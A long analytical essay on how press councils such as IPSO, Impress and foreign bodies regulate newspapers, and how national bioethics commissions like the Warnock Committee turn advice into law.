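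The episode also shows a limit of formal independence. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, wanted the minister to order the BSA to drop three live complaints against The Platform. New Zealand law bars ministers from directing such a body's decisions on individual complaints, but a government with a majority can abolish the body.

A law could instead define the regulator's remit by what an outlet does, such as regularly presenting news and current affairs to the public. This would cover The Platform however people listened to it, but it would also give a captured regulator much more to control. When ABC kept Kimmel's interview with Talarico off television in 2026, it could still put the interview on YouTube, because the FCC's equal-time rules do not apply there.

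## Do press councils work when newspapers can refuse to join?

New Zealand's government plans to rely on the Media Council after the BSA. The Media Council is a press council, a body through which publishers and journalists apply a code of ethics to their own trade. Sweden has had one since 1916. A press council can get a correction for someone a member newspaper has misrepresented. But it struggles to restrain a publisher that profits from breaking the code, because most councils depend on publishers for money and members.

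Britain has faced this problem since the 1940s. Successive governments have wanted newspapers to answer to someone, but have not wanted to license them as Ofcom licenses television channels.

### How a complaint moves through a press council

The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) handles complaints against most large British newspapers and magazines. A reader normally has four months from publication to complain, or up to a year if the article is still online. IPSO's staff first decide whether the complaint describes a possible breach of the Editors' Code, the industry's rulebook. If it does, the publisher can try to settle it with the complainant. If they can't agree, IPSO investigates, and a committee made up mostly of people from outside the industry decides.

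When the committee upholds a complaint, it can make the publisher print a correction or the ruling and can specify where, but it cannot order an apology.

In January 2025 The Telegraph reported on its front page that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant. The newspaper had used a study for Thames Water but miscalculated. Press Gazette reported that IPSO upheld complaints about the article, a comment piece that repeated the claim, and a Daily Mail article that reused it. The rulings corrected the record, but many people who saw the headline will never have seen the correction.

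The Code also limits what IPSO can do. Its discrimination clause protects individuals, not groups. A newspaper column could accuse refugees in general of sexual crimes, as the councillor video on Facebook did, without breaking this clause, although the accuracy clause might apply. A third of the complaints to IPSO in 2025 mentioned discrimination. A committee mostly of editors writes the Code, so the industry decides whether groups get this protection.

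### From the first Royal Commission to phone hacking

British publishers have usually reformed their system of self-regulation when they feared a law. In 1949 a Royal Commission recommended a voluntary council that would include people from outside the press. Publishers set one up only after an MP introduced a bill for a statutory council in 1952, and they left out the outside members. A third commission found "flagrant breaches of acceptable standards" in 1977 and asked for a written code, but the council did not produce one. In *When Does Press Self-Regulation Work?*, Finkelstein and Tiffen (2015) take this history as evidence that press self-regulation has failed.

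The council's rulings had little effect on newspapers that didn't respect it. In 1987 about 40% of the complaints it upheld were against The Sun. After losing one case, the paper printed the verdict, repeated the original allegations and accused the complainant of "scuttling to the Press Council".

The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) replaced the council in 1991, on the advice of a committee chaired by the lawyer David Calcutt. Two years later Calcutt reviewed the PCC and called it "set up by the industry, financed by the industry, dominated by the industry". He recommended a statutory tribunal with the power to impose fines, but the government did not create one.

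The PCC then failed its most serious test, which was phone hacking at the News of the World, Rupert Murdoch's Sunday tabloid. In 2007 a journalist and a private detective went to prison for hacking the phones of Prince William and his staff for the paper. When The Guardian reported in 2009 that the hacking had been much more widespread, the PCC said it had seen no new evidence of this. It had little chance of finding any, because it could not demand documents or take sworn testimony. In July 2011 The Guardian revealed that the News of the World had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The PCC withdrew its 2009 report, and the government asked the judge Brian Leveson to lead a public inquiry.

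Leveson found that the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) had no real independence from the industry. It had serving editors on its board, relied on voluntary contributions that were too small for its work, and campaigned for self-regulation while claiming to judge the press. It did not monitor compliance with the Code or open investigations on its own initiative.

Publishers could also leave the PCC. Richard Desmond, who owned the Daily Express, withdrew his newspapers, and his companies did not seem to suffer for it. Any large publisher that disliked a ruling could threaten to do the same, and if the PCC stood by the ruling and the publisher left, the PCC would lose both money and reach.

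### The Royal Charter and two rival regulators

In his November 2012 report, Leveson proposed that publishers create a new regulator themselves, but that it be independent of them and able to fine them. Lara Fielden, a former BBC journalist who had also worked for Ofcom, gave the inquiry evidence on foreign press councils. Fielden (2012), in *How radical are the Leveson principles?*, found elements of several foreign systems in the proposals, though none of those systems offered a complete model for Britain.

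The new system was meant to be voluntary, independent and self-regulatory, the three qualities that Fielden examined in *A Royal Charter for the Press* (Reuters Institute, 2013). These are hard to combine because a regulator shows its independence by making decisions that its members dislike, and if membership is voluntary, those members may leave.

The main parties in Parliament set up the system through a Royal Charter, a formal grant by the monarch, rather than an ordinary press law. They required a two-thirds majority in each House of Parliament for any change to the Charter, to protect it from the government of the day. The Charter created the Press Recognition Panel (PRP), which assesses whether a regulator that applies for recognition meets 29 criteria, including independence, financial sustainability and effective handling of complaints. The PRP does not hear complaints against newspapers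 itself.

Most large publishers refused to take part, arguing that politicians had written the Charter and could rewrite it, even if the two-thirds rule made that difficult. In September 2014 they replaced the PCC with IPSO, which "has not and does not intend to seek recognition", according to its *News & analysis* page.

The Press Recognition Panel (PRP) has recognised only one regulator, Impress, which it approved in October 2016. Impress passed its latest review in 2025 (PRP, *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria*, 2025). It can order a publisher to apologise, which IPSO cannot. But its members are mostly small local and online publishers, and no national title has joined (PRP, *PRP Annual Recognition Report February 2025*, 2025).

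Publishers also objected to Impress itself, because most of its early money came from a charity funded by the family of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the News of the World. An arrangement through intermediaries kept Mosley from directing Impress's decisions, and in 2017 the High Court rejected the industry's challenge to its recognition. Even so, tabloid editors were unlikely to join a body whose main donor had campaigned against them.

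The Guardian, the Financial Times, The Independent and the Evening Standard joined neither regulator and handle complaints themselves. Most of Britain's national newspapers belong to a regulator that does not meet the official standard for independence, and none belong to the one that does.

### Section 40: making it expensive to stay out

Parliament had planned to use legal costs to make recognition attractive. In an English libel case, the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 would have changed this for claims against news publishers, including libel and privacy claims.

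Suppose a businessman sued a newspaper for libel. If the newspaper had not joined a recognised regulator, it would normally have had to pay both sides' costs, even if it won. If it had joined, it would normally not have had to pay the businessman's costs, even if it lost, because he could have used the regulator's cheap arbitration scheme instead. A judge could depart from either rule if arbitration could not have settled the dispute, or if the result would have been unjust.

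Supporters thought the exchange was fair because most people cannot afford to sue a newspaper, and a publisher that denied them cheap arbitration would bear the cost. Publishers replied that the law would punish accurate journalism. A rich person could bring a hopeless case against a small newspaper and make it pay for both sides' lawyers, so its editor might decide not to write about that person. The judge's discretion reduced this danger, but a small newspaper could not safely budget on the assumption that a judge would spare it those costs.

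Nobody found out which side was right, because section 40 needed a minister's order to take effect and no minister made one. For the first three years there was also no recognised regulator for publishers to join. The government announced in 2018 that it would repeal the section, and Parliament did so in the Media Act 2024. Ministers said several times that IPSO's existence had removed the need for the post-Leveson measures, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *New report* (2024).

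That reasoning rewarded the publishers for refusing to cooperate. They had set up an unrecognised regulator to avoid the Charter, and ministers then treated that regulator as a reason to drop the incentive for recognition. A smaller incentive survives. Courts can award extra damages for outrageous misconduct against a publisher that does not belong to a recognised regulator, but this has not persuaded any national newspaper to join Impress.

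### What IPSO's 2025 figures count

IPSO says that in 2025 it received 6,534 complaints and enquiries, investigated 555, and resolved more than two-thirds of those 555 in favour of the public (Journalism.co.uk, *IPSO Annual Report*). Press Gazette's breakdown of the 555 shows a less impressive result.

| What happened to the complaint | Number |
|---|---|
| Publisher and complainant settled it | 193 |
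| IPSO did not rule because someone else's complaint took the lead | 191 |
| IPSO found no breach | 62 |
| Complainant did not pursue it | 56 |
| IPSO upheld it at least in part | 53 |

The settled and upheld complaints add up to 246, which is 44% of the 555 complaints IPSO reports having investigated. IPSO's figure of 68% appears to leave out 191 complaints that were not lead complaints. This reasonably avoids counting the same dispute repeatedly, but IPSO should then also leave them out of the number it reports having investigated. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026) points out that without them the number falls to 364, the same as in 2023.

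The PRP prefers to measure successes as a share of all complaints. By that measure, fewer than 4% of complaints were settled or upheld in 2025, and fewer than 1% led to a finding that a newspaper had broken the Code. The PRP concludes that IPSO acts as "a de facto trade body". The PRP has a stake in the argument, because it has little to do if most publishers ignore the recognition system.

The 1% figure is a poor measure of leniency, because a single article can attract thousands of complaints. In 2022 IPSO received 38,658 complaints, most about Jeremy Clarkson's column in The Sun on the Duchess of Sussex. IPSO ruled in 2023 that the column was sexist, but one ruling among tens of thousands of complaints barely changes the percentage. The Spectator drew 469 complaints in 2025 over seven articles.

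AI-generated complaints may make these totals even less useful. In 2026 IPSO received 25,000 complaints over articles about Misan Harriman, the chair of London's Southbank Centre. It notified the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, about complaints it thought AI had generated, according to Press Gazette's *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints*.

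Settlements are also hard to interpret. Hacked Off, a group that campaigns for stricter press regulation, argues in a post republished by Inforrm that exhausted complainants often accept whatever token remedy the publisher offers. It says that a complaint takes five to six months on average to reach a ruling, and that nearly a thousand people gave up in 2025. Some complainants will have settled out of fatigue, but others will have wanted a quick correction more than a formal ruling. IPSO's figures don't show how many were in each group, and Hacked Off offers no survey of complainants that does.

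### The fine that IPSO has never imposed

IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million, a power the PCC did not have. But it must first hold a standards investigation, which it can open for "serious and systemic" breaches of the Code or other significant concerns. Hacked Off notes that the industry chose "serious and systemic" over "serious or systemic", so one grave breach or a long series of minor ones may not be enough. IPSO has not opened a standards investigation or issued a fine since it began work in 2014.

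The Jewish Chronicle, a weekly newspaper, came closest to an investigation by IPSO, the press regulator. Between 2018 and 2021 IPSO upheld several complaints against the newspaper, which also made a number of libel payouts. IPSO trained the newspaper's staff and considered an investigation in December 2021, but decided to see first whether the training had worked. Complaints about accuracy fell, and IPSO stopped actively monitoring the newspaper's standards in February 2023.

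In 2024 the newspaper removed a freelance journalist's series of articles about the war in Gaza after others questioned them, and apologised. It then introduced checks on new freelancers, hired more newsroom staff and gave an editor responsibility for standards. IPSO decided that an investigation was "not appropriate at this time", according to Press Gazette. The newspaper's response was substantial, and the earlier training may have done some good. But IPSO had already tried guidance once, and the second failure came little more than a year after IPSO stopped monitoring the newspaper.

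IPSO argues that it does not need to punish publishers to improve them. Its chief executive, Charlotte Dewar, said that working with publishers was the most effective approach, but that "if a standards investigation is required, we will conduct one" (quoted in Tobitt, 2023, *Nearly ten years on IPSO looks unlikely to launch standards investigation*). She was responding to a review, commissioned by IPSO, by the retired civil servant Bill Jeffrey, who agreed that IPSO should not investigate merely to prove that it could. Jeffrey also found that IPSO had "influenced the industry for the better" (IPSO, *Independent reviews*).

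A sanction that a regulator never uses can still deter publishers, but only if they think it might be used. An earlier reviewer, Joseph Pilling, reported in 2016 that publishers took the threat of an investigation very seriously and thought one was inevitable. By 2023 Jeffrey considered the chance of one "remote". If publishers have reached the same conclusion, the £1 million fine no longer gives them much reason to obey the Code.

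IPSO has nothing between a ruling on a single article and a full standards investigation, so Jeffrey recommended that it consider a category of "serious breach" that could lead to a fine. This would let IPSO punish one very harmful article without having to prove that a whole newspaper was badly run.

Jeffrey saw "no sign of improper influence by the industry on complaints decisions" at IPSO, though he acknowledged "constraints" in its governance, according to InPublishing. The people who decide complaints may be impartial, but publishers don't need to influence individual rulings, because editors wrote the code and IPSO cannot change its rules without the publishers' agreement.

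Publishers also fund IPSO, and in 2024 they agreed a five-year settlement, according to IPSO's *Annual Report 2024*. This protects IPSO better than yearly contributions would, because publishers cannot cut its funding straight after an unwelcome ruling. But like the Oversight Board, IPSO must eventually ask the companies it judges for more money.

### Membership, money and sanctions in five other countries

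Fielden compared press councils in several democracies in *Regulating the Press* (2012), which she submitted to Leveson. The arrangements below are as they stood then.

| Country | Membership | Funding | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Voluntary | Publishers' and journalists' organisations | Published ruling and a small administrative charge |
| Germany | Voluntary | Publishers' and journalists' organisations, with a state subsidy | Published reprimand |
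| Denmark | Compulsory for newspapers and broadcasters | Media companies | Order to publish a ruling, backed by criminal penalties |
| Ireland | Voluntary, with an advantage in libel cases | Publishers | Published ruling |
| Australia | Voluntary | Mainly publishers | Published ruling |

Ireland has the closest thing to a working version of section 40. Under its Defamation Act 2009, a newspaper that belongs to the Press Council and follows its code can use this to help show that it published a story fairly and responsibly. Fielden noticed that Desmond, who had left the British PCC, remained in the Irish system. This suggests even a reluctant publisher will join if membership has a commercial benefit. But this is only one case, and Desmond shared control of his Irish newspaper with a local company, which may have had its own reasons to stay.

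The Irish incentive is also gentler than the British one. A newspaper outside the Irish council loses a helpful argument in court, but does not have to pay the legal costs of someone who sued it and lost. British publishers would have found it much harder to describe this kind of incentive as a punishment for telling the truth.

Denmark makes membership of its press council compulsory. An editor who refuses to publish a ruling can face a fine or even prison, yet Denmark regularly ranks among the countries with the freest press. This is strong evidence against the warning, often made by British and Australian publishers, that any legal backing for a press council would lead to state control. It is weaker evidence that Britain could safely copy the system, because the Danish justice minister appoints the council's members, and that power would matter more under a government that wanted to intimidate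 journalists.

Sweden's voluntary press council has gained wide acceptance without severe penalties. The country's press ombudsman told Fielden that Swedish publishers had "a desire to behave decently". If he was right, the council works partly because publishers already share its aims, and the same rules could work less well in a country with more ruthless newspapers.

News Limited, Murdoch's Australian company, left the Australian Press Council after the council criticised an Adelaide newspaper's coverage of the 1979 state election, and stayed out until 1987. News Limited later cut its funding to the council by A$100,000 because it disapproved of a research project. West Australian Newspapers left in 2012. The remaining large publishers then agreed to give four years' notice before leaving, which at least prevents them from leaving immediately after a ruling.

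In 2012, a government inquiry led by Ray Finkelstein, a former federal judge, proposed a stronger remedy. Membership would have become compulsory and public money would have replaced publishers' contributions, while the council's existing standards stayed in place. The council could have ordered a newspaper to publish a ruling or a reply but could not have fined it. An editor who defied the council could eventually have faced proceedings for contempt of court. That was a reasonable objection to the plan, though one newspaper executive exaggerated it absurdly by comparing the plan to Stalin's Soviet Union. The government did not adopt the plan.

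Fielden's comparison is useful for finding existing arrangements and seeing how they work in practice. It cannot isolate the effect of any single rule, because the countries also differ in libel laws, newspaper markets and public trust in journalists.

### When self-regulation works

Drawing on an Australian government taskforce, Finkelstein and Tiffen say an industry can be trusted to regulate itself when no strong public interest is at stake, failure would do little harm, and companies have a commercial reason to comply. They add that companies may also cooperate to protect themselves from rogue competitors.

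Australian market researchers fit this description. If salespeople pretend to be conducting surveys, the public stops answering real ones, so honest research firms want to stop this practice. Their self-regulation was credible enough for the government to exempt them from the national "Do Not Call" register.

Tabloid newspapers often have an incentive to invade people's privacy, because such stories may increase sales and competitors may copy them instead of complaining. Piers Morgan, who edited the News of the World in the 1990s, wrote in his memoirs about stealing a rival's exclusive interview despite a copyright warning. He expected to pay at most £50,000 in damages and thought the story was worth it. A press council that could only ask him to print a ruling would not have deterred him.

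Finkelstein and Tiffen's argument is persuasive about these newspapers, though Finkelstein was also defending his own rejected proposal. It applies less well to publishers that compete on reliability. As readers see more false stories online, these publishers may gain more from showing that they accept outside complaints.

For *Get on TRACK* (2025), Daphne Koene, the secretary of the Dutch press council, gathered the views of 144 experts and stakeholders in 18 European countries. Respondents said that a good council helps the public distinguish journalism from other information. But almost all of them also said that the public hardly knew the councils existed, and many called councils without binding sanctions "toothless tigers".

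Most respondents wanted press councils to include some members from outside journalism, because otherwise journalists would be judging themselves. Germany's council has no such members, and its defenders argued that outsiders do not understand how journalists work. Some outsiders may not, but a council can teach them about deadlines and sources more easily than it can persuade the public that editors judge each other impartially.

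Koene says her report is not a scientific study. Its respondents had an interest in press councils, so it is a good guide to what practitioners think is wrong. It cannot show how often councils fail or whether her remedies would work.

In *How effective is media self-regulation?*, Fengler, Eberwein and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,762 journalists in 14 countries online about how much press councils, ethics codes, ombudsmen and newer forms of criticism, such as comments on social media, affected professional standards. Journalists can report whether their colleagues worry about a council before publishing, which complaint statistics don't record. But the survey measures what journalists believe, and they may credit an ethics code for caution that comes from the newspaper's lawyers. To measure the effect on conduct, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of newspapers before and after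 they joined or left a council.

The link between councils and public trust is just as hard to establish. Steel, Conboy and colleagues (2021) interviewed journalists, regulators and campaign groups in countries with high press freedom. Their *Submission of evidence to the press regulator IMPRESS* reports that people trusted the system more where they knew more about the regulator, especially in Finland and Norway, and advises Impress to raise its public profile. Publicity might help, but Finns and Norwegians trust most of their institutions and may trust their press councils for the same reasons. British readers who hear more about a regulator that no national newspaper has joined could easily trust the system less.

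## How do national bioethics commissions turn advice into rules?

A national bioethics commission advises a government on moral questions in medicine and biology. Unlike a press council, which can make a member newspaper print a correction, it usually cannot make a clinic or a drug company do anything. Its advice becomes a rule only if a legislature, ministry or regulator adopts it. Most commissions have had far less effect than the British committee that proposed a limit on embryo research in 1984. Parliament made that limit law in 1990, and it still binds every laboratory in the country, public or private.

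### Members without power

Some commissions close once they have reported, or when the president who appointed them leaves office. Others are permanent and take up new questions as they arise. *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (Köhler, Reis and Saxena, 2020) gathered answers from 87 committees in 84 countries. The typical committee had 15 members. Almost all included someone from medicine, 83% had a philosopher or ethicist, and 77% had a lawyer.

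Governments appointed the members of 70% of the committees, and only 35 of the 87 expressed no concerns about their independence. The typical committee had the equivalent of two full-time staff and issued only two reports or opinions in a year, and 21 committees made no ethics recommendations to their governments in 2017. The committees reported this information themselves, so the true record is unlikely to be better.

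Commissions lack power for a good reason. Their members are not elected, and a minister's invitation is too weak a mandate for powers such as closing a clinic. Capron (2017), who directed the staff of a US commission in the early 1980s, called persuasion a commission's "only true power" in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*.

### Why the Warnock Committee chose 14 days

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978, when Britain had almost no law on the technique. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry. Her committee of 16 included doctors, lawyers, a biologist and a theologian.

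The committee set aside the question of when life begins and asked how people ought to treat an embryo. Most members concluded that an embryo deserves some protection, though less than a child or an adult does, and that valuable research could justify using one. They then needed to set a point at which the research must stop.

About two weeks after fertilisation, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks where the body will form. Until then an embryo can still split into identical twins, so it is not yet one potential individual. The committee recommended a limit of 14 days. A limit in days is also practical, because an inspector can check a date in a laboratory's records more easily than the state of an embryo.

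PET's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos*, a commentary from a British fertility and genomics charity, presents the twinning argument as an odd basis for such an important rule. Its reason is that no embryo in a research laboratory will become an individual, whether or not it could have been twins. The objection is fair if the committee was looking for when an embryo acquires rights. But the committee also needed a line that people with different moral views could accept, and any such line will look arbitrary to someone who expects it to follow from a single theory. Three members rejected even this compromise and opposed all research on embryos.

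### How Parliament made the limit binding

In 1985 the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban embryo research. It won a large majority at its first major vote but ran out of time. Scientists and doctors meanwhile set up a voluntary licensing body. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has pointed out that by the time Parliament returned to the subject, research was going on without legally binding regulation.

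Ministers offered Parliament a choice between banning all embryo research and permitting it for limited purposes. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to permit it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first.

Powell's bill probably helped, because researchers who feared a complete ban had a strong reason to accept a law that regulated them. British newspaper publishers never faced a ban, and they fought regulation much harder.

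The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Private clinics need its licence to offer IVF, and private laboratories need one to study embryos. The HFEA inspects them, sets conditions, and can suspend or revoke a licence. The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human* explains that the Warnock Committee had recommended both the licensing authority and a criminal offence for unauthorised use of an embryo. Ministers appoint the HFEA's members, but the law bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing it. In an interview for PET's *Meeting Mary Warnock*, Warnock named the regulator and the 14-day rule as the two best things her committee did.

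A US federal ethics board proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, before Britain received the same advice. The limit never became US law, but scientists still use it as a guide, according to the Baker Institute (2022). Congress has instead refused federal money for research that destroys embryos since the mid-1990s. That restriction doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, whereas Britain's rules apply regardless of who funds the research.

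### Proposals to extend the limit

For most of its history, the 14-day limit did not stop any research, because scientists could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for only about a week until 2016, when two teams reached 12 or 13 days. The ethicist Anna Smajdor, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, suggests that the rule may have been "no more than a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". This helps to explain why scientists accepted the limit so readily, but it applies less to the licensing system, which constrained laboratories from the start.

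In 2017 Jonathan Montgomery, former chair of Britain's independent Nuffield Council, wrote that Parliament would be unlikely to consider a change without "a much more clearly articulated scientific case" (Nuffield Foundation, *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*).

Several official bodies have since favoured a longer limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. The HFEA proposed the same maximum for Britain in November 2024, with researchers applying case by case (PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024)). On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended 30 days, which would give researchers more scope to study early organs and the closing of the neural tube, the tissue that becomes the brain and spinal cord. To go beyond 14 days, researchers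 would have to justify a time limit for each project, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence condition.

The Council drew on a public dialogue that included a summit of 110 people. Smajdor objects that the public learned about the likely benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most from the change and whose earlier promises about embryo research now look exaggerated. The objection is serious because nobody yet knows how many miscarriages such research would prevent. Project-by-project licensing would partly answer it, since applicants would have to defend a specific benefit. However, the HFEA would judge their case, and it has itself asked for a longer limit.

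Only Parliament can make the change. It would have to amend the Act, including its reference to the primitive streak, which appears long before day 28.

### American commissions after 1980

The first US commission, created by Congress in 1974, wrote the Belmont Report on research ethics. Congress and later presidents set up a series of successors, but there was no licensing authority to apply their advice.

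| Body | Years | Created by | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's Commission | 1980–1983 | Congress | States adopted its definition of death |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | 1988–1990 | Congress | Published no reports |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission | 1996–2001 | Bill Clinton | Proposed a cloning ban that Congress did not pass |
| President's Council on Bioethics | 2001–2009 | George W. Bush | Set out competing views on embryo research and human enhancement |
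| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | 2010–2016 | Barack Obama | Advised against new rules for synthetic biology |

The President's Commission had the clearest success. Ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, and state laws differed on whether such a patient was dead. In 1981 the commission proposed a model law that counted the irreversible loss of all brain function as death. According to *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017), every state adopted a statute modelled on the commission's report.

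Capron thinks a commission can be the "final stop" on questions like the definition of death, where years of debate have already produced broad agreement. The commission also made a proposal on compensating people injured in medical research. Experts largely agreed about that too, but federal research offices failed to act for four decades. Compensation would have needed a budget, whereas a new definition of death cost the government little.

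Unlike its successors, the President's Commission could also require any federal agency to respond to its recommendations. The agency had to publish a recommendation for public comment within 60 days, then adopt it or explain publicly why not within another 180 days. Capron admits that this power was weaker than it looked, since only Congress could punish an agency that ignored the deadline, and nobody could press for an answer after the commission closed. The agencies took a decade to carry out one recommendation, a single set of rules for all federally supported research on people.

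After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, Clinton's commission recommended a federal ban on cloning to create a child. Hardly anyone in Congress defended such cloning, but members disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research, and no ban passed.

Politicians can also find advice useful without following it. In 1994 a federal panel recommended funding some research on embryos created for research. Clinton rejected that recommendation within hours but adopted many of the others. Brian and Cook-Deegan argue that the panel helped him by taking a more radical position, which let him place himself to its right.

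### Elizabeth Blackburn's removal

George W. Bush announced the President's Council on Bioethics in August 2001, in a speech about federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. Its first chair, Leon Kass, wanted members to explore competing moral views in depth, and Bush's executive order freed them from having to reach a single position.

Two scientists on the Council, Elizabeth Blackburn and Janet Rowley, came to think that it was misrepresenting the science. In *Reason as Our Guide* (Blackburn and Rowley, 2004), they complained that the Council had refused their requests for changes to a report on human enhancement. For example, the report quoted a researcher who said that the real goal of research on ageing was "to keep people alive forever", but the Council declined to add more representative views. They also thought that the Council's report on stem cells failed to make clear how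 much better scientists understood embryonic cells than most adult ones.

On 27 February 2004, a week before their essay appeared, the White House ended the terms of Blackburn and William May, an ethicist. Officials replied to critics that both members' two-year terms had already expired. One response in *Taking the Stem Cell Debate to the Public* (Zon, Zoloth and Kadereit, 2004) called Blackburn's dismissal "very alarming" and the Council "irrelevant to the scientific community".

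Gilbert Meilaender, another member, denies that Bush stacked the Council. In *On Bioethics in Public*, published in The New Atlantis, he cites a journalist's early forecast that the original 18 members would split evenly on embryonic stem cell research and 10 to 8 against cloning embryos for research. He considers the forecast remarkably close to what happened. This is good evidence that the original membership was not stacked, but it does not settle the complaint about Blackburn, because replacing two people can change the majority in such an evenly divided group.

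Brown's *Three Ways to Politicize Bioethics* quotes Kass as accepting that the Council was political "in the best sense of the term", by which he meant that it included diverse views, avoided jargon and engaged the public. That defence is only convincing if members can disagree with the president who appointed them and keep their seats. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have better protection, since the trustees can remove them only for breaking a code of conduct.

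### Synthetic biology and the last US commission

In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a private research organisation, announced that it had made a bacterial cell controlled by a genome its scientists had built from chemicals. Obama asked his new commission to examine the risks and benefits. In December the commission advised against both a moratorium and new regulations. It wanted existing agencies to coordinate their work, keep assessing the risks and report publicly on their progress.

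The commission advised against creating a new regulator for the field, and Congress did not create one. That is weak evidence of influence, because Congress might well have done nothing anyway. Unlike the 1980 body, the commission could not demand a published answer from each agency, so outsiders had no simple way to tell which of its 18 recommendations the government had accepted.

The commission held its final meeting in August 2016. Neither Donald Trump's first administration nor Joe Biden's replaced it, so the United States went more than eight years without a national bioethics commission. No successor is known to have started work since. Capron wants Congress to create a permanent commission whose members the president would appoint to limited, staggered terms, which would give both branches a stake in its work.

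### France's standing committee and Britain's private one

Capron's model comes partly from France, which set up its National Consultative Ethics Committee in February 1983. The committee has survived every change of president since. Presidents, parliament, ministries, universities and members of the public can bring it questions, and it had issued more than 120 reports by 2017.

The French committee also has a regular chance to influence the law. Parliament revises the country's bioethics law every few years, and the committee organises a public consultation first. In 2017 it supported opening fertility treatment with donated sperm to single women and lesbian couples, and parliament did so in 2021. But Emmanuel Macron had backed the change in his presidential campaign, so the committee may have given him support for a decision he had already made. *Embryo research and stem cells in France*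 (Willows, 2026) considers what the next revision might mean for research on embryos, stem cells and embryo models grown from stem cells.

The Nuffield Council has no official mandate. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set it up in 1991. The Council chooses its own subjects, and no minister can dismiss its members after an unwelcome report, but the government doesn't have to reply to it. It also has a possible conflict of interest, because the Wellcome Trust and the Medical Research Council, which both fund biological research, have helped to fund it. That doesn't discredit its report on embryo research, but a critic of such research could reasonably want a second opinion.

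### How much influence do commissions have?

*A Broader Bioethics* (Schwartz, 2017) reviewed four decades of American commissions and found that only two reports, the Belmont Report and the report on the definition of death, had an "indisputably transformative" effect on public policy. Governments often ignored or rejected the rest of the advice. Schwartz thinks this is partly because the commissions were independent. A commission that worked more closely with officials might give them more usable advice, but officials would also find it easier to influence the commission.

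Researchers have tried to measure commissions' influence by counting citations in academic journals, court rulings and legislative proceedings. Schwartz considers such counts helpful but incomplete, because a commission can also draw attention to a problem that others later solve. In his view, US commissions have used this power narrowly, writing mostly about new biotechnology and research on people, and very little about whether patients could afford care.

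In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, published a study of bioethics in US public policy. Brian and Cook-Deegan draw on that study and a report by the Institute of Medicine to list many jobs a commission can do, including proposing regulations, helping judges, identifying emerging problems, educating the public, calming a controversy and delaying a decision. They conclude that there are no agreed criteria for judging a commission.

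Some of these jobs are worth doing even if no law changes. But having so many makes failure almost impossible to prove, because a commission that changed no policy can say it was educating the public, and a government that wanted to avoid a decision can call the delay deliberation. Capron says politicians sometimes do use commissions this way, as a "dumping ground".

The two clearest successes, the 14-day limit and the definition of death, had good arguments behind them, but in both cases doctors or scientists also wanted legal certainty, and legislators could write the advice into law almost unchanged.

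### Do commissions narrow public argument?

The sociologist John Evans thinks commissions can harm public debate even when governments follow their advice. He distinguishes "thick" arguments, about which ends people should pursue, from "thin" ones, about how best to achieve a few ends that are taken for granted. An argument over whether humans should redesign their descendants is thick, while arguments over whether a patient consented to a treatment, or whether its benefits outweigh its risks, are thin.

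In *What is Bioethics?*, Evans argues that thin arguments came to dominate because of social changes, above all the growth in the 1970s and 1980s of a bureaucratic state that wanted ethical advice. Such arguments appeal to officials, who can apply a short list of principles to thousands of cases without choosing between religions or philosophies.

Evans's 2002 book on human genetic engineering, *Playing God?*, traces this process. In the account summarised by Wolpe's (2003) review, scientists and theologians at first argued openly about whether to improve the human species. Scientists who feared legislation then narrowed their stated aim to relieving suffering and helped steer the debate into advisory commissions. Bioethicists filled the commissions, and the argument about ends faded from public life.

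Wolpe admires the book but thinks Evans makes his case too easily. Evans doesn't count writers who argue about ultimate ends as bioethicists, which excludes Kass and some of the field's founders. Bioethicists also debate these ends constantly in books, lectures and newspapers. Wolpe suggests that a liberal democracy should discuss them in those places and in its pulpits, rather than in presidential commissions.

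The Warnock case counts partly against Evans. The 14-day limit is a very thin rule, since an inspector can apply it by checking a date. But MPs had a thick debate about the moral status of the embryo before they voted, because they had to decide whether to allow the research at all. Evans's criticism has more force when an agency adopts a commission's principles directly, since the public may then never hear the argument about ends.

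Bush's Council tried to revive that argument. Meilaender cites Evans in the Council's defence, and accepts that a body exploring rival goals will rarely agree and will make few policy recommendations. Such a body is of little help to a government that needs a rule within a year.

Amy Gutmann and James Wagner, who led Obama's commission, defended a different approach in *Reflections on Democratic Deliberation in Bioethics* (2017). According to Kaebnick's *Public Practices and Personal Perspectives* (2017), they think a commission deliberates democratically when it hears from diverse people, gives reasons and weighs evidence carefully. *Exploring the Meaning of Democratic Deliberation over Synthetic Biology* (Gusmano and Kaebnick, 2014) reports that the commission had already made democratic deliberation one of its five principles for synthetic biology, and wanted the process to include "all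 stakeholders".

Capron's experience supports them, because discussion changed people's views on a thick question. Some members of the President's Commission at first believed that doctors should never withdraw life-sustaining treatment. They changed their minds after working through other end-of-life questions, starting from the agreed point that patients may refuse treatment that would not give them an outcome they value.

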